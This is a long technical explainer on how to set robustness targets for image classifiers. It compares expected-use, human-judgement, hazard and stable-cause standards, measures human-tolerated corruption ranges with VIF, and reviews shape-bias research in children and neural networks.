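The defence may also fail against any other kind of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the rules it was designed for. But when the researchers altered background pixels as much as they liked, leaving the digits readable, its accuracy fell to zero. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

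The hazard standard is hard to apply because nobody can list every danger or predict what an attacker will try next. Gilmer and colleagues admit that their scenarios are only sketches, and they recommend starting with attacks that people have already made on real systems. An earlier spam filter, for example, targeted spammers' deliberate misspellings. It was useful against that common trick, even though it did not stop all spam.

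The authors partly disagreed about what to do when the attacker's abilities are uncertain. Most favored assuming that a system is less secure if it makes more errors on ordinary test pictures. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, replied that it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other classifiers. He thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. His view seems more useful for choosing a target, since it treats the presence of attackers as something to estimate.

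### Stable cause

The stable-cause standard depends on what makes a label correct. A photograph deserves the label "cow" because it shows a cow, whether or not it also shows grass. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, calls the rule that grass predicts cows an unintended shortcut. Freiesleben and Grote describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on incidental details such as hooks at the edges of X-rays. They also imagine a COVID-19 classifier that relies on pelvis shape because most of its positive training cases were women.

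A shift counts under this standard if it leaves the link between object and label intact. Moving the cow to a beach counts, and so does removing the hooks or replacing the X-ray machine. A change in the link itself does not count. Freiesleben and Grote note that a dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but were less common with the variants of 2022. It would be unreasonable to expect a classifier trained on the symptoms of 2020 to handle this change without new data.

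This standard links old images to new ones, which covariate shift alone does not do. If the features that make something a cow stay the same, an old picture of a cow on grass is evidence about a new picture of a cow on a beach.

The training pictures may not reveal which features are causal. Freiesleben and Grote call separating causes from mere associations "tremendously hard" and say that nobody can readily use the idea to design new defences. The standard could also discourage the use of helpful clues, such as a pasture around a blurred brown shape that is probably a cow.

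Even without knowing the whole mechanism, developers can change one suspicious feature at a time, such as by pasting the cow onto sand or cropping out the hooks, and check whether the answer changes. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers varied the weights of diagnostic markers to check that the predictions tracked medically meaningful information. These tests catch only the clues that someone already suspects. A classifier can use the pasture as evidence as long as it still recognises cows elsewhere.

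### Whether all four standards depend on human perception

The other three standards might seem to be forms of human judgement too. Classes such as "chair" are human categories, and people label the training pictures. Expected use and hazard both count errors, and an error is a disagreement with one of those labels. Stable cause also seems to depend on human judgement, because it is hard to say what makes something a chair apart from people treating it as one.

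This is convincing for chairs. No instrument detects them, and if almost everyone who sees a carved tree stump calls it a chair, no further test could prove them wrong. It is less convincing for stop signs. A stop sign on a shirt may look exactly right, but drivers do not have to obey it, so the correct label for the car's purposes depends on traffic rules as well as appearance.

The argument is weakest when the label comes from a measurement. In *Deep Learning Assessment of Tumor Proliferation in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, Shah, Rubadue and colleagues (2016) predicted gene activity from pictures of breast tumour tissue. The correct answers came from measuring RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes, not from anyone's opinion of the pictures. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both rank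 the tumours in the same order.

A correlation of 0.60 shows that the pictures contained information about a label that nobody had assigned by looking, though it leaves plenty of room for error and doesn't measure how well a pathologist could have done. The review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022) lists other studies that predict gene mutations and the presence of Epstein–Barr virus from tissue slides with the standard pink and purple stain.

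In *Deep learning increases the availability of organism photographs taken by citizens*, a network identified the species of bees in photographs with 83% to 85% accuracy. Fifty biologists averaged 53.7% on a test of nine photographs. If their average were the standard, a classifier could misidentify almost half the bees and still pass.

The biologists had different levels of knowledge, so bee specialists might have done much better. The meaning of the result also depends on where the correct answers came from. If specialists identified the bees by eye, some people can see the differences, and the only problem is which people to ask. If the answers came from DNA, even specialists might miss a signal that the network detected.

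Human judgement can also be too demanding a standard. *Application of wings interferential patterns (WIPs) and deep learning (DL)* describes a network that identifies mosquitoes from the coloured patterns that light makes in their thin wings. It recognised 108 of 113 pictures of the genus *Culex*, but its results for individual species ranged from 0% to 100%, some of them based on only two pictures. Different lighting could remove these colours even though a person could still see the wing clearly. The human standard would then require the classifier to identify the mosquito without the patterns it relies on.

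With measured labels, a team can test a shift without asking anyone what they see. It can photograph the same mole with an old camera and a new one, then compare both predictions with the biopsy result. That result doesn't depend on the picture, so it would stay the same even if the picture were completely black. The team therefore still has to decide when a picture contains too little information for a prediction, and people's ability to read the picture is no longer a reliable guide.

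Human conventions still play a part. Pathologists usually read biopsies through a microscope, and biologists have to decide how different two groups' DNA must be before the groups count as separate species. People also choose which classes are worth having. All four standards therefore depend on human purposes, but only some labels depend on how people see the image the classifier receives.

### Two classifiers compared

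The table applies the four standards to five shifts, using two classifiers as examples. One reads road signs for a car, and the other predicts from a photograph of a mole whether a biopsy would find melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The entries are judgements, and the details of a real project could change some of them.

| Shift | Expected use | Human judgement | Hazard | Stable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
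| **Road signs:** fog | Counts according to how often cars drive in fog | Counts until drivers cannot read the sign | Counts heavily, since a missed sign can cause a crash | Counts, since fog does not alter the sign |
| Blur | Counts, since cars move and shake | Counts until drivers cannot read the sign | Counts heavily, especially at speed | Counts |
| Stickers | Barely counts if they are rare | Counts while the sign is readable | Counts heavily if someone may want a crash | Counts, since a defaced stop sign is still a stop sign |
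| Sketches | Barely counts | Counts, with the label "stop sign" | Counts if the car might brake for a drawing | Does not count, since traffic rules do not apply to a drawing |
| New camera | Counts if the maker plans to change cameras | Counts if drivers can read signs in its pictures | Counts heavily, since every new car could fail in the same way | Counts |
| **Moles:** fog | Does not count indoors | Counts until dermatologists cannot judge the mole | Barely counts if staff can retake the picture | Counts, since the tissue is unchanged |
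| Blur | Counts, since staff take some pictures in a hurry | Counts until dermatologists cannot judge the mole | Counts heavily if nobody notices the blur | Counts |
| Stickers | Counts if staff put labels beside moles | Counts unless the sticker hides the mole | Counts if a label could lead to a missed cancer | Counts |
| Sketches | Does not count | Counts only if dermatologists can diagnose from a drawing | Does not count if nobody would rely on one | Does not count, since an artist may leave out what matters |
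| New camera | Counts if clinics will use it | Counts if dermatologists do as well with its pictures | Counts heavily, since a whole clinic could miss cancers | Counts |

Blur and new cameras are the easiest cases, since all four standards give reasons to include them for both classifiers. The standards differ most on sketches, and for road signs they even imply different correct labels. A person asked what a drawing shows will say "stop sign", but a car should not stop for it. The team has to decide whether its class means "looks like a stop sign" or "requires traffic to stop" before it can count errors.

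The new clinic camera shows a weakness in the human standard that readers could easily miss in the table. Dermatologists might do equally well with pictures from both cameras while the classifier does much worse on the new ones, because it relied on some detail that only the old camera recorded. Asking dermatologists would establish only that the new pictures are good enough for people. Finding out whether they are good enough for the classifier would require testing it on new-camera pictures of moles with known biopsy results.

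A team can combine the standards instead of choosing one. It can use stable cause to decide whether the old labels still apply, and expected use and hazard to decide how much effort to put into each shift. Where people determine the label by looking, as they do for most road signs, the team can use human judgement to set the maximum strength of a shift. For moles, it would need biopsy results instead.

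The tolerance also depends on the job. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a classifier that supports clinical decisions much less variation than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A team building the road-sign classifier could allow accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points in any fog where drivers still read signs as well as in clear air. To test this, the team has to find out how thick the fog can get before drivers make more mistakes.

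## Measuring which image changes people can see through

The road-sign team could show drivers pictures of signs in increasingly dense fog and count their mistakes to find the thickest fog in which they still read signs well. The team would need a scale for the fog's strength and a rule for deciding when drivers have started to do worse. Hu and colleagues developed both for other kinds of image change and used them to write requirements that a computer can check. They use the term "human-tolerated range" for the strengths over which people's recognition does not measurably fall.

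Hu and colleagues' checklist of dangers left eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise (random speckle) and two alterations of colour, "RGB" and "colour jitter". Software applies each change at an adjustable setting, but the settings are a poor measure of how much an image has visibly changed. The same brightness setting can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one. The settings also don't show whether a given amount of blur is stronger than a given amount of frost. Hu and colleagues rejected the average squared difference between pixels as a common scale because it does not match how much change people see.

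### A measure of visual change

Researchers used a formula called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) to estimate how much information a person can get from the altered picture, as a share of what the person could get from the original. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. A program splits both pictures into wavelets, which are small patterns of light and dark in different sizes. It treats the change to each pattern as a weakening plus added noise. It then adds a little more noise to represent the limits of human vision, so that details too faint to see barely count.

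A simplified version with a single pattern shows the arithmetic. Suppose the pattern has variance S in the original, the alteration multiplies it by g and adds noise of variance N, and human vision adds noise of variance E. The information that gets through, in bits, is

½ log₂(1 + g²S / (N + E)).

Let S be 15 and E be 1. The original has g = 1 and N = 0, so it provides ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Noise of variance 4 reduces this to ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, so VIF is 0.5. Fading the pattern to 45% of its strength without noise would also leave about 1 bit. Doubling its strength instead would provide nearly 3 bits, for a VIF of about 1.5. VIF can therefore exceed 1 when an alteration makes a picture clearer.

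Hu and colleagues define visual change, Δv, as follows:

- Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if VIF is greater than 1.
- Δv = 1 − VIF in all other cases.

They use another formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, to predict whether people can see the change at all. The rule for VIF above 1 depends on the assumption that improving a picture won't make its contents harder to recognise. A Δv of 1 means all the visual information is gone. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a barely visible layer of frost has a Δv of 0.005, and two heavier layers have 0.71 and 0.96.

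### The experiment with people

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants had to choose between "car" and "not car". A pattern of noise between pictures cut short any further processing in the brain. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, with strengths that covered the whole achievable range of Δv. Five people judged each picture, which produced 40,000 answers each for the altered pictures and the originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, and the researchers discarded answers from people who failed checks for misunderstanding and spam.

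People's answers for the original photographs matter because people make mistakes even with clear pictures when they see them for a fifth of a second. Comparing their answers for the altered pictures only with the official labels would have counted those mistakes as effects of the frost or blur.

Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. For each interval, they used a binomial test to check whether people had done worse than with the originals by more than chance could explain. The limit of the human-tolerated range is the lowest Δv at which the drop in performance is statistically significant. (The paper's printed rule selects the first interval with a p-value of at least 0.05, which may be a slip, since the usual convention is below 0.05.) They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, which is how often the answers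 for the altered and original versions of a picture agreed.

| Change | Limit for accuracy, ImageNet | Limit for consistency, ImageNet | Limit for accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Limit for consistency, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
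| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

These values come from the paper's table, but the text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet. Anyone who needs that limit should recompute it from the published answers.

Most of the limits are surprisingly high. People distinguished cars from other things as well as before until blur reached a Δv of about 0.98, which means it had removed 98% of the visual information as measured by VIF. With colour jitter, they began to do worse at 0.48. Δv therefore measures how much a picture has changed, but two changes with the same Δv can differ greatly in how much they hinder recognition. Other image statistics have the same problem. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests programs that find people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, includes smoke and dust that reduce contrast almost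 equally. One program found 39% of the people in the heaviest smoke, but only 6% in the heaviest dust.

A team therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of change, but it may not need a separate experiment for every variant. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell in much the same way across four types of noise, and likewise across five types of blur, so results for one type of noise or blur could be used for the other types of the same kind.

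For contrast, people's accuracy stayed steady up to 0.77, but their answers for individual pictures became less consistent from 0.28. New errors and new correct answers may have cancelled out, as in the earlier example of 90 signs read correctly in clear air and in fog. Nobody saw both versions of a picture, so the comparison is always between different people, who would sometimes disagree even if the picture were unchanged. Hu and colleagues allow for this by using the least altered pictures as the baseline for consistency.

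Test sets made without an experiment on human perception can miss the range of changes people tolerate. The five strengths in ImageNet-C go beyond that range for brightness and cover only part of it for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of the five for every corruption because it often hides the object. Judging this by eye takes much less work than an experiment, but it results in the same cut-off for changes that may not be equally hard for people to see through.

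### The two requirements

Each limit becomes part of a requirement for classifiers. Let A be a classifier's accuracy, and let S be how often it gives an altered picture the same label as the original. The requirements are:

- Correctness preserved: A(pictures with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ A(originals).
- Predictions preserved: S(pictures with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ S(pictures with Δv ≤ ε).

Here t_c and t_p are the limits for accuracy and consistency, which for frost are 0.84 and 0.91. The small number ε sets which pictures count as the least altered. The researchers compare with these rather than the originals because S for the originals is 100% by definition, which may be unattainable. A team can check the second requirement with unlabelled pictures.

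A classifier can meet one requirement and fail the other. In a small example from the paper, ResNet-50 correctly labels one of three photographs and two of six brightened versions, so its accuracy stays at 33%. But it does not preserve its predictions, because it keeps its original label for only five of the six brightened versions, compared with all three of the least brightened.

To test a real classifier, Hu and colleagues draw many random batches of pictures, alter them within the tolerated range and estimate how far accuracy falls. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, they used 200 batches of 50. The estimated fall was 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The classifier passes if the researchers can be 95% confident that the true fall is zero or less, which requires the upper limit of the estimate to be no greater than zero:

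0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145.

This is above zero, so ResNet-50 has not been shown to meet the requirement. The corresponding figure for consistency, 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085, is also too high. Hu and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that ResNet-50 "does not satisfy either of the requirements". The estimated fall in accuracy is smaller than its standard deviation, so the true fall could well be zero.

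The test is also close to impossible to pass. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of the originals. With the same standard deviation, it would have to score about 100.5% on the noisy pictures to pass. None of the 13 classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training on such changes, but the strictness of the test probably contributed. Larger batches would reduce the uncertainty, and allowing a small fall in accuracy would make the test easier to pass. The road-sign requirement, for example, allows a fall of at most two percentage points. ResNet-50 would meet that limit, since the upper limit of its fall is about 1.5 points.

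### A scale based on people's mistakes

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses people's accuracy as the scale instead of an image formula. It uses existing data from laboratory experiments in which people sorted pictures into 16 classes. The data cover 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength, with four participants per condition. They also include 28 accuracy scores on undistorted pictures for comparison.

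Differences in raw accuracy are hard to compare, because scores on clear pictures bunch up just below 100%. A fall from 99% to 95% means five times as many errors, while a fall from 54% to 50% hardly matters, yet both are four points. Xu and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy a to its logit,

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale the first fall is about 1.65 and the second about 0.16.

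The score of a condition is Glass's Δ, a standard measure of effect size that has nothing to do with Δv:

Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, and the logits of individual accuracy among people who see undistorted pictures have a standard deviation of 0.5. The logit of 95% is 2.94 and that of 70% is 0.85, so the score is (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5 ≈ −4.2, or about four standard deviations worse than normal. The formula leaves out the variation among people who saw the distorted pictures because some distortions affect people very unequally, and dividing by that larger variation would make those distortions look milder than they are.

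The score still depends on how much people vary on undistorted pictures. In the real data the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the invented group had varied that little, the same fall would have given a score of −7.5. Scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if their reference groups are the same or very similar.

An effect size is more useful here than a significance test. Xu and colleagues also ran a rank test, but its p-value is about 0.0015 whenever all four participants in a condition score below all 28 reference scores, no matter how far below. The p-value is therefore the same for pictures at 10% of full contrast, which people recognise far more often than chance, and for pictures at 1%, where they are guessing.

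To group the conditions, the researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores, and four curves fitted best:

- The reference regime contains undistorted and very lightly distorted pictures.
- In the near-OOD regime, accuracy falls moderately.
- In the far-OOD regime, it falls a long way, at a rate that depends on the distortion.
- In the extreme-OOD regime, people do no better than chance, which with 16 classes is 6.25%.

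Out-of-distribution (OOD) here means unlike what people normally recognise with ease, since nobody has a list of everything a person has ever seen. People did not score significantly above chance in 11 of the 65 conditions. Xu and colleagues exclude this extreme regime from comparisons between people and classifiers, because neither group's mistakes mean much when the pictures contain too little information. A team setting a target for a classifier also can't rely on human judgement to label pictures in this regime.

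The other boundaries are less firm. Earlier experimenters happened to choose these conditions, and few are in the far regime, so a different selection could move the boundaries. However, the classes people confused with each other depended more on the regime than on the type of distortion, which is some evidence that the grouping reflects a real difference.

With Δv, a computer can check whether a new frosted picture is within the tolerated range. Xu and colleagues' score applies to a whole condition, and a team has to recruit people again for every new strength. But the score works for any change that can be shown to people, including rotations and sketches, and it measures how large the loss is as well as where it first appears.

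### Viewing time and the number of choices

Hu and colleagues' experiment and the one behind Xu and colleagues' scale both showed each picture for 200 milliseconds. The short time is meant to make the comparison with machines fair, since most image classifiers process a picture in a single pass. But it can make people seem much less tolerant of image changes than they are.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured how pose affects recognition in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered three-dimensional models of 51 kinds of object, both upright and in unusual poses. For each picture, 24 people chose between two names. Twelve of them saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds, and a noise pattern immediately followed each picture. Everyone later saw the same pictures again without a time limit.

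| Viewing time | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited (about 2 seconds on average) | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Unusual poses appear to fall outside the range of changes people tolerate when images are shown for 150 milliseconds, but clearly fall within it when they are shown for two seconds. Having seen the pictures before may have helped people slightly in the test with unlimited viewing time, although the researchers expected this effect to be negligible because the task was so easy. Five image networks averaged 67.1% on the unusual poses, so people look either about as fragile as those networks or far more reliable, depending on the viewing time.

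Extra viewing time made no difference for upright objects, so a short viewing time narrows the range people can see through more for some image changes than for others. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment in which the time people needed to recognise an everyday object grew in proportion to its angle from upright. A fixed limit of 200 milliseconds would therefore hurt recognition most at large rotations.

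When human performance sets the target for a classifier, people should be given as much viewing time as the job allows. A driver can often look at a sign twice, and a dermatologist can study a photograph of a mole for minutes. The 200-millisecond limit is appropriate for testing whether a classifier resembles the first moments of human vision, but it would probably be too lenient as a standard for what a classifier should withstand in a car or a clinic.

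The number of possible answers also matters, because people who cannot recognise a picture can still guess. If someone recognises a share r of the pictures and guesses evenly among c classes for the rest, their accuracy is

r + (1 − r) / c.

Suppose fog reduces r from 100% to 80%. Accuracy falls to 90% with two classes and to about 81% with 16. Half of the loss does not show up in the two-class test, so its limit will tend to be higher. Hu and colleagues used "car or not car" to keep costs down. Shen and colleagues later used 16 classes with 7,718 participants.

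The choice of answers can matter as much as the number of them. Ollikka and colleagues took the wrong answers from a network's mistakes, so one of their pairs was "stretcher" and "matchstick". A person who had no idea what the picture showed might still rule out the matchstick after reading the choices. The road-sign team should have drivers choose among the signs its classifier must tell apart, including pairs that look alike in fog. Otherwise it might measure only how well drivers can tell that a sign is there.

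### The number of answers and the choice of pictures

A limit defined by statistical significance depends on how many people take part. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on clear pictures, and an interval of Δv contains 125 answers. Accuracy in that interval has to drop by about 3.2 points before a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it. With 12,500 answers, a drop of about 0.3 points is enough. If accuracy declines gradually, the limit will therefore fall at a weaker image change in the larger experiment. Recruiting more participants would make people appear less tolerant and the classifier's requirement easier to meet.

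Hu and colleagues checked whether their limits were stable by repeating the analysis on random subsets of 60% of the pictures. The curves did not differ significantly from those for the full set. This is good evidence that the limits did not depend on a few pictures, but it is a weak test of how sample size affects them. In the example above, using 60% of the answers would raise the smallest detectable drop only from 3.2 points to about 4.1.

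Very small samples cause the opposite error. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between undistorted pictures and pictures rotated by 90 degrees, but only four people saw the rotated pictures. The adjusted p-value was about 0.015 and the cut-off was 0.01, so a few more participants might have made the difference significant. In the same data, one condition with no added noise differed significantly from the reference, so something else must explain that difference, perhaps the participants or another setting of that experiment.

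A better rule is to first choose the largest fall in accuracy that the team is willing to ignore, then collect enough answers to rule out anything bigger. Suppose drivers read 98% of signs correctly in clear air, and the team wants to show that a certain fog lowers their accuracy by less than two points. If the fog makes no difference, about 840 answers in each condition give a 90% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. This assumes independent answers, so the team would need more if each driver judges many signs. With this rule, a larger experiment makes the limit more precise instead of systematically lowering it. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the rule could work well in practice. People's accuracy declined slowly at first and then rapidly beyond a turning point, so moderate changes to the permitted fall might not move the limit very far.

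Average accuracy can also hide which pictures a change affects most. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that people's accuracy on a set of small photographs varied strongly with how long the pictures took to label and how much the labellers agreed. Suppose 90% of road-sign pictures are easy, and drivers get 99% of them right with or without fog. The other 10% show distant or partly hidden signs, and fog reduces accuracy on these from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.1% to 94.1%. Reporting accuracy on the difficult signs separately would reveal the larger drop.

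Hu and colleagues' requirements also average over strengths. The researchers look for a drop in people's accuracy within each interval of strength, but they compute the classifier's accuracy over the whole tolerated range. A classifier with 99% accuracy on the original images could keep that accuracy on nine-tenths of the altered images, fall to 80% on the most heavily altered tenth, and still lose less than two points overall. A team that allows a small fall in accuracy should therefore apply the limit to each interval.

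Even the order of strength levels may hold only on average. AegisBench checks that pictures change in the intended direction on average from one level to the next, but notes that an individual picture can change in the opposite direction.

### Rotation and viewpoint

Δv works only for some kinds of change. VIF compares patterns at the same place in both pictures, so it can handle frost, noise and blur. Rotating a photograph by 20 degrees moves most of the patterns to different places, even though the picture loses almost nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to changes in the pixels, as opposed to geometric ones. Newer measures that use neural networks may cover more kinds of change, but Shen and colleagues caution that the scope of these measures may depend unpredictably on the pictures used to train them.

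For rotation in the plane of the picture, the team can use the angle as the scale, but it has to be clear whether it is asking people to notice the rotation or to recognise the object. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) reports that people notice the rotation of a natural picture at about 3.6 degrees. They can still recognise objects at far larger angles. In Xu and colleagues' data, the scores for a quarter turn were not significantly different from normal, though those for upside-down pictures were. A team that took 3.6 degrees as its limit would therefore require almost no robustness to rotation from its classifier.

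Viewpoint is harder, because moving the camera around an object can reveal or hide different parts. Ollikka and colleagues found that people who had little time often failed to identify an object when its long axis pointed towards them, as with a violin seen from one end. They also made errors when a telling detail, such as the face of a watch, was hidden. The same rotation can therefore be harmless for one object and confusing for another, so no single angle works as a limit for all classes.

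Researchers also can't show each participant one object from every angle, because recognising it once makes the other views easier to recognise. They have to either divide the views among many people, which raises the cost, or use unfamiliar artificial objects, but those results may apply less well to watches and violins.

### New collections of pictures

The CIFAR-10 limits in the table above come from a second experiment by Hu and colleagues. The limit for accuracy under frost was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and under JPEG compression it was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures have such low resolution that they look blurry before any change is applied, which may leave people with less information to spare. But the limit for consistent answers under changes of contrast was higher on CIFAR-10 (0.86) than on ImageNet (0.28), so a team could not correct for low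 resolution by lowering every limit by the same amount.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a limit can be reused only for pictures of the same kind, such as road scenes from one geographic area taken with cameras of the same resolution and quality. The fog limit that the road-sign team measured with its current camera might therefore be wrong for a new camera, and a change of camera is one of the shifts the classifier has to handle. The team would have to show drivers foggy pictures from the new camera before using those pictures to decide whether the classifier still meets its requirement.

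## The human preference for shape and how it is measured in classifiers

People recognise objects despite so many kinds of change that a general explanation seems likely. They may judge objects mainly by shape, which frost, a new camera or a coat of paint leaves mostly unchanged. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, suggest that this may be why people so easily recognise line drawings and ancient cave paintings.

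Psychologists call the human preference for shape "shape bias" and have studied it mostly in children who are learning words. Computer scientists use the same name for a score they give to classifiers, but they measure it with a very different task.

### Children learning a new word

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published one of the first experiments on which features of an object children attend to when they learn its name. According to Scientific American, a researcher showed a child a wooden toy, called it a "dax" and then brought out seven other toys. Some had the dax's shape but were larger or smaller, some were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher held up one toy and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which was the dax.

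Children mostly chose toys with the same shape, even when the size or texture was different. *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (Diesendruck and Bloom, 2003) reports that the preference in this experiment was stronger at three than at two. Children did not favour shape when they heard no name and had to pick the toy that "goes with" the first one. The type of word matters too. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) describes further experiments by the group that ran this one, in which three-year-olds applied a new noun to objects of the same shape but a new adjective to objects of the same colour or texture.

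Psychologists disagree about what causes this preference. On one account, children learn it from naming. Many early nouns, such as "ball" and "chair", refer to things of similar shape, so children come to attend to shape whenever they hear a new noun. Children who know more such nouns show a stronger preference, which supports this account. On the other account, children believe that nouns refer to kinds of things and that shape is a good clue to an object's kind. If so, they should use shape whenever they think about kinds, even when no one has named the object.

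Diesendruck and Bloom tested this with Hebrew-speaking children in Israel. They made four sets of unfamiliar objects. Each set had a target and three other objects, one matching the target only in shape, one only in colour and one only in material. Different groups of children heard different questions about the same objects. The table gives the average number of times, out of four, that they chose the matching shape. Guessing would give 1.33.

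| Question about the target | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Which one has the same (invented) name? | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Which one is of the same kind? | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Which one goes with it? | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Which one shares a fact about its kind, such as being for use in the kitchen? | 2.7 | – |
| Which one shares an incidental fact, such as being a birthday present? | 2.0 | – |

Children asked about kinds chose by shape as often as children who heard a name, which is good evidence that the preference isn't limited to naming at this age. Children asked about incidental facts also chose by shape more often than chance, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest, after the fact, that children who thought there was a correct answer fell back on shape.

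The experiment did not investigate where the preference comes from. The two-year-olds averaged 32 months old, and Pereira and Smith report that attention to shape in naming tasks grows between 18 and 30 months, so these children could have learned the preference from nouns and then extended it to other questions about kinds. A later review, *The shape of thought* (2008), argues that the preference appears early and comes from children's general understanding of categories.

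Other information can override the preference for shape, whatever its origin. Diesendruck and Bloom compare two earlier experiments on what objects are for. Children still named objects by shape when the function was as simple as wiping up water, but they no longer favoured shape when it was painting four parallel lines, which a tool is unlikely to do by accident.

Cross-cultural evidence shows that children don't need English grammar to treat solid objects differently from substances. English distinguishes countable things ("a cup") from stuff ("some sand"), whereas Japanese has no such count nouns. Barner and Snedeker (2006) cite a study in which Japanese two-year-olds still distinguished solid objects from substances when extending a new word. They report that children generally extend names for solid objects by shape and names for substances by material. But Japanese and Israeli children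 grow up hearing names for cups and balls too, so these results do not rule out learning from naming.

In *Lessons from the Shape Bias*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues call the shape bias robust but note that laboratories define and test it differently, and that seemingly minor changes to the task can alter the results. Researchers who test classifiers have had the same problem.

### Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

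Geirhos and colleagues first showed people and networks pictures with little or no texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. This could mean that the networks relied on texture, or that they had not been trained on such pictures. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

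They made these cue-conflict images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the look of another using the layers of a trained network. At a given layer, let Fᵢ(p) be how strongly feature i responds at position p. The program describes texture by the sums

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p)·Fⱼ(p),

which record how strongly features i and j occur together across the whole picture. Rearranging the positions does not change the sums, so they contain no information about where anything is. To put elephant skin on a cat, the program adjusts the pixels of a new image until two things are true: its features at each position are close to those of the cat photograph, and its sums G are close to those of the elephant skin.

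The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 classes. For man-made objects, a "texture" was often a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

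The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people's answers matched the shape in 95.9% of the cases where they matched either one. ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 22.1% of such cases and the texture in the rest. It gave one image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

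One possible reason is that texture is enough for ImageNet, as Efros's slide claims. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among their top five answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But even a patch this small can contain a piece of an outline as well as a piece of fur, so the result does not show that all the useful information was texture.

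### How the scores rose

In 2018 all four networks scored below 50%. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023) that several models scored close to people or above them. The table combines results from both papers.

| Observer | Year of the paper | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2018 | 96% |
| VGG-16 | 2018 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 2018 | 22% |
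| GoogLeNet | 2018 | 31% |
| AlexNet | 2018 | 43% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 2023 | 57% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 2023 | 80% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 2023 | 87% |
| Parti | 2023 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | 2023 | 93% |
| Imagen | 2023 | 99% |

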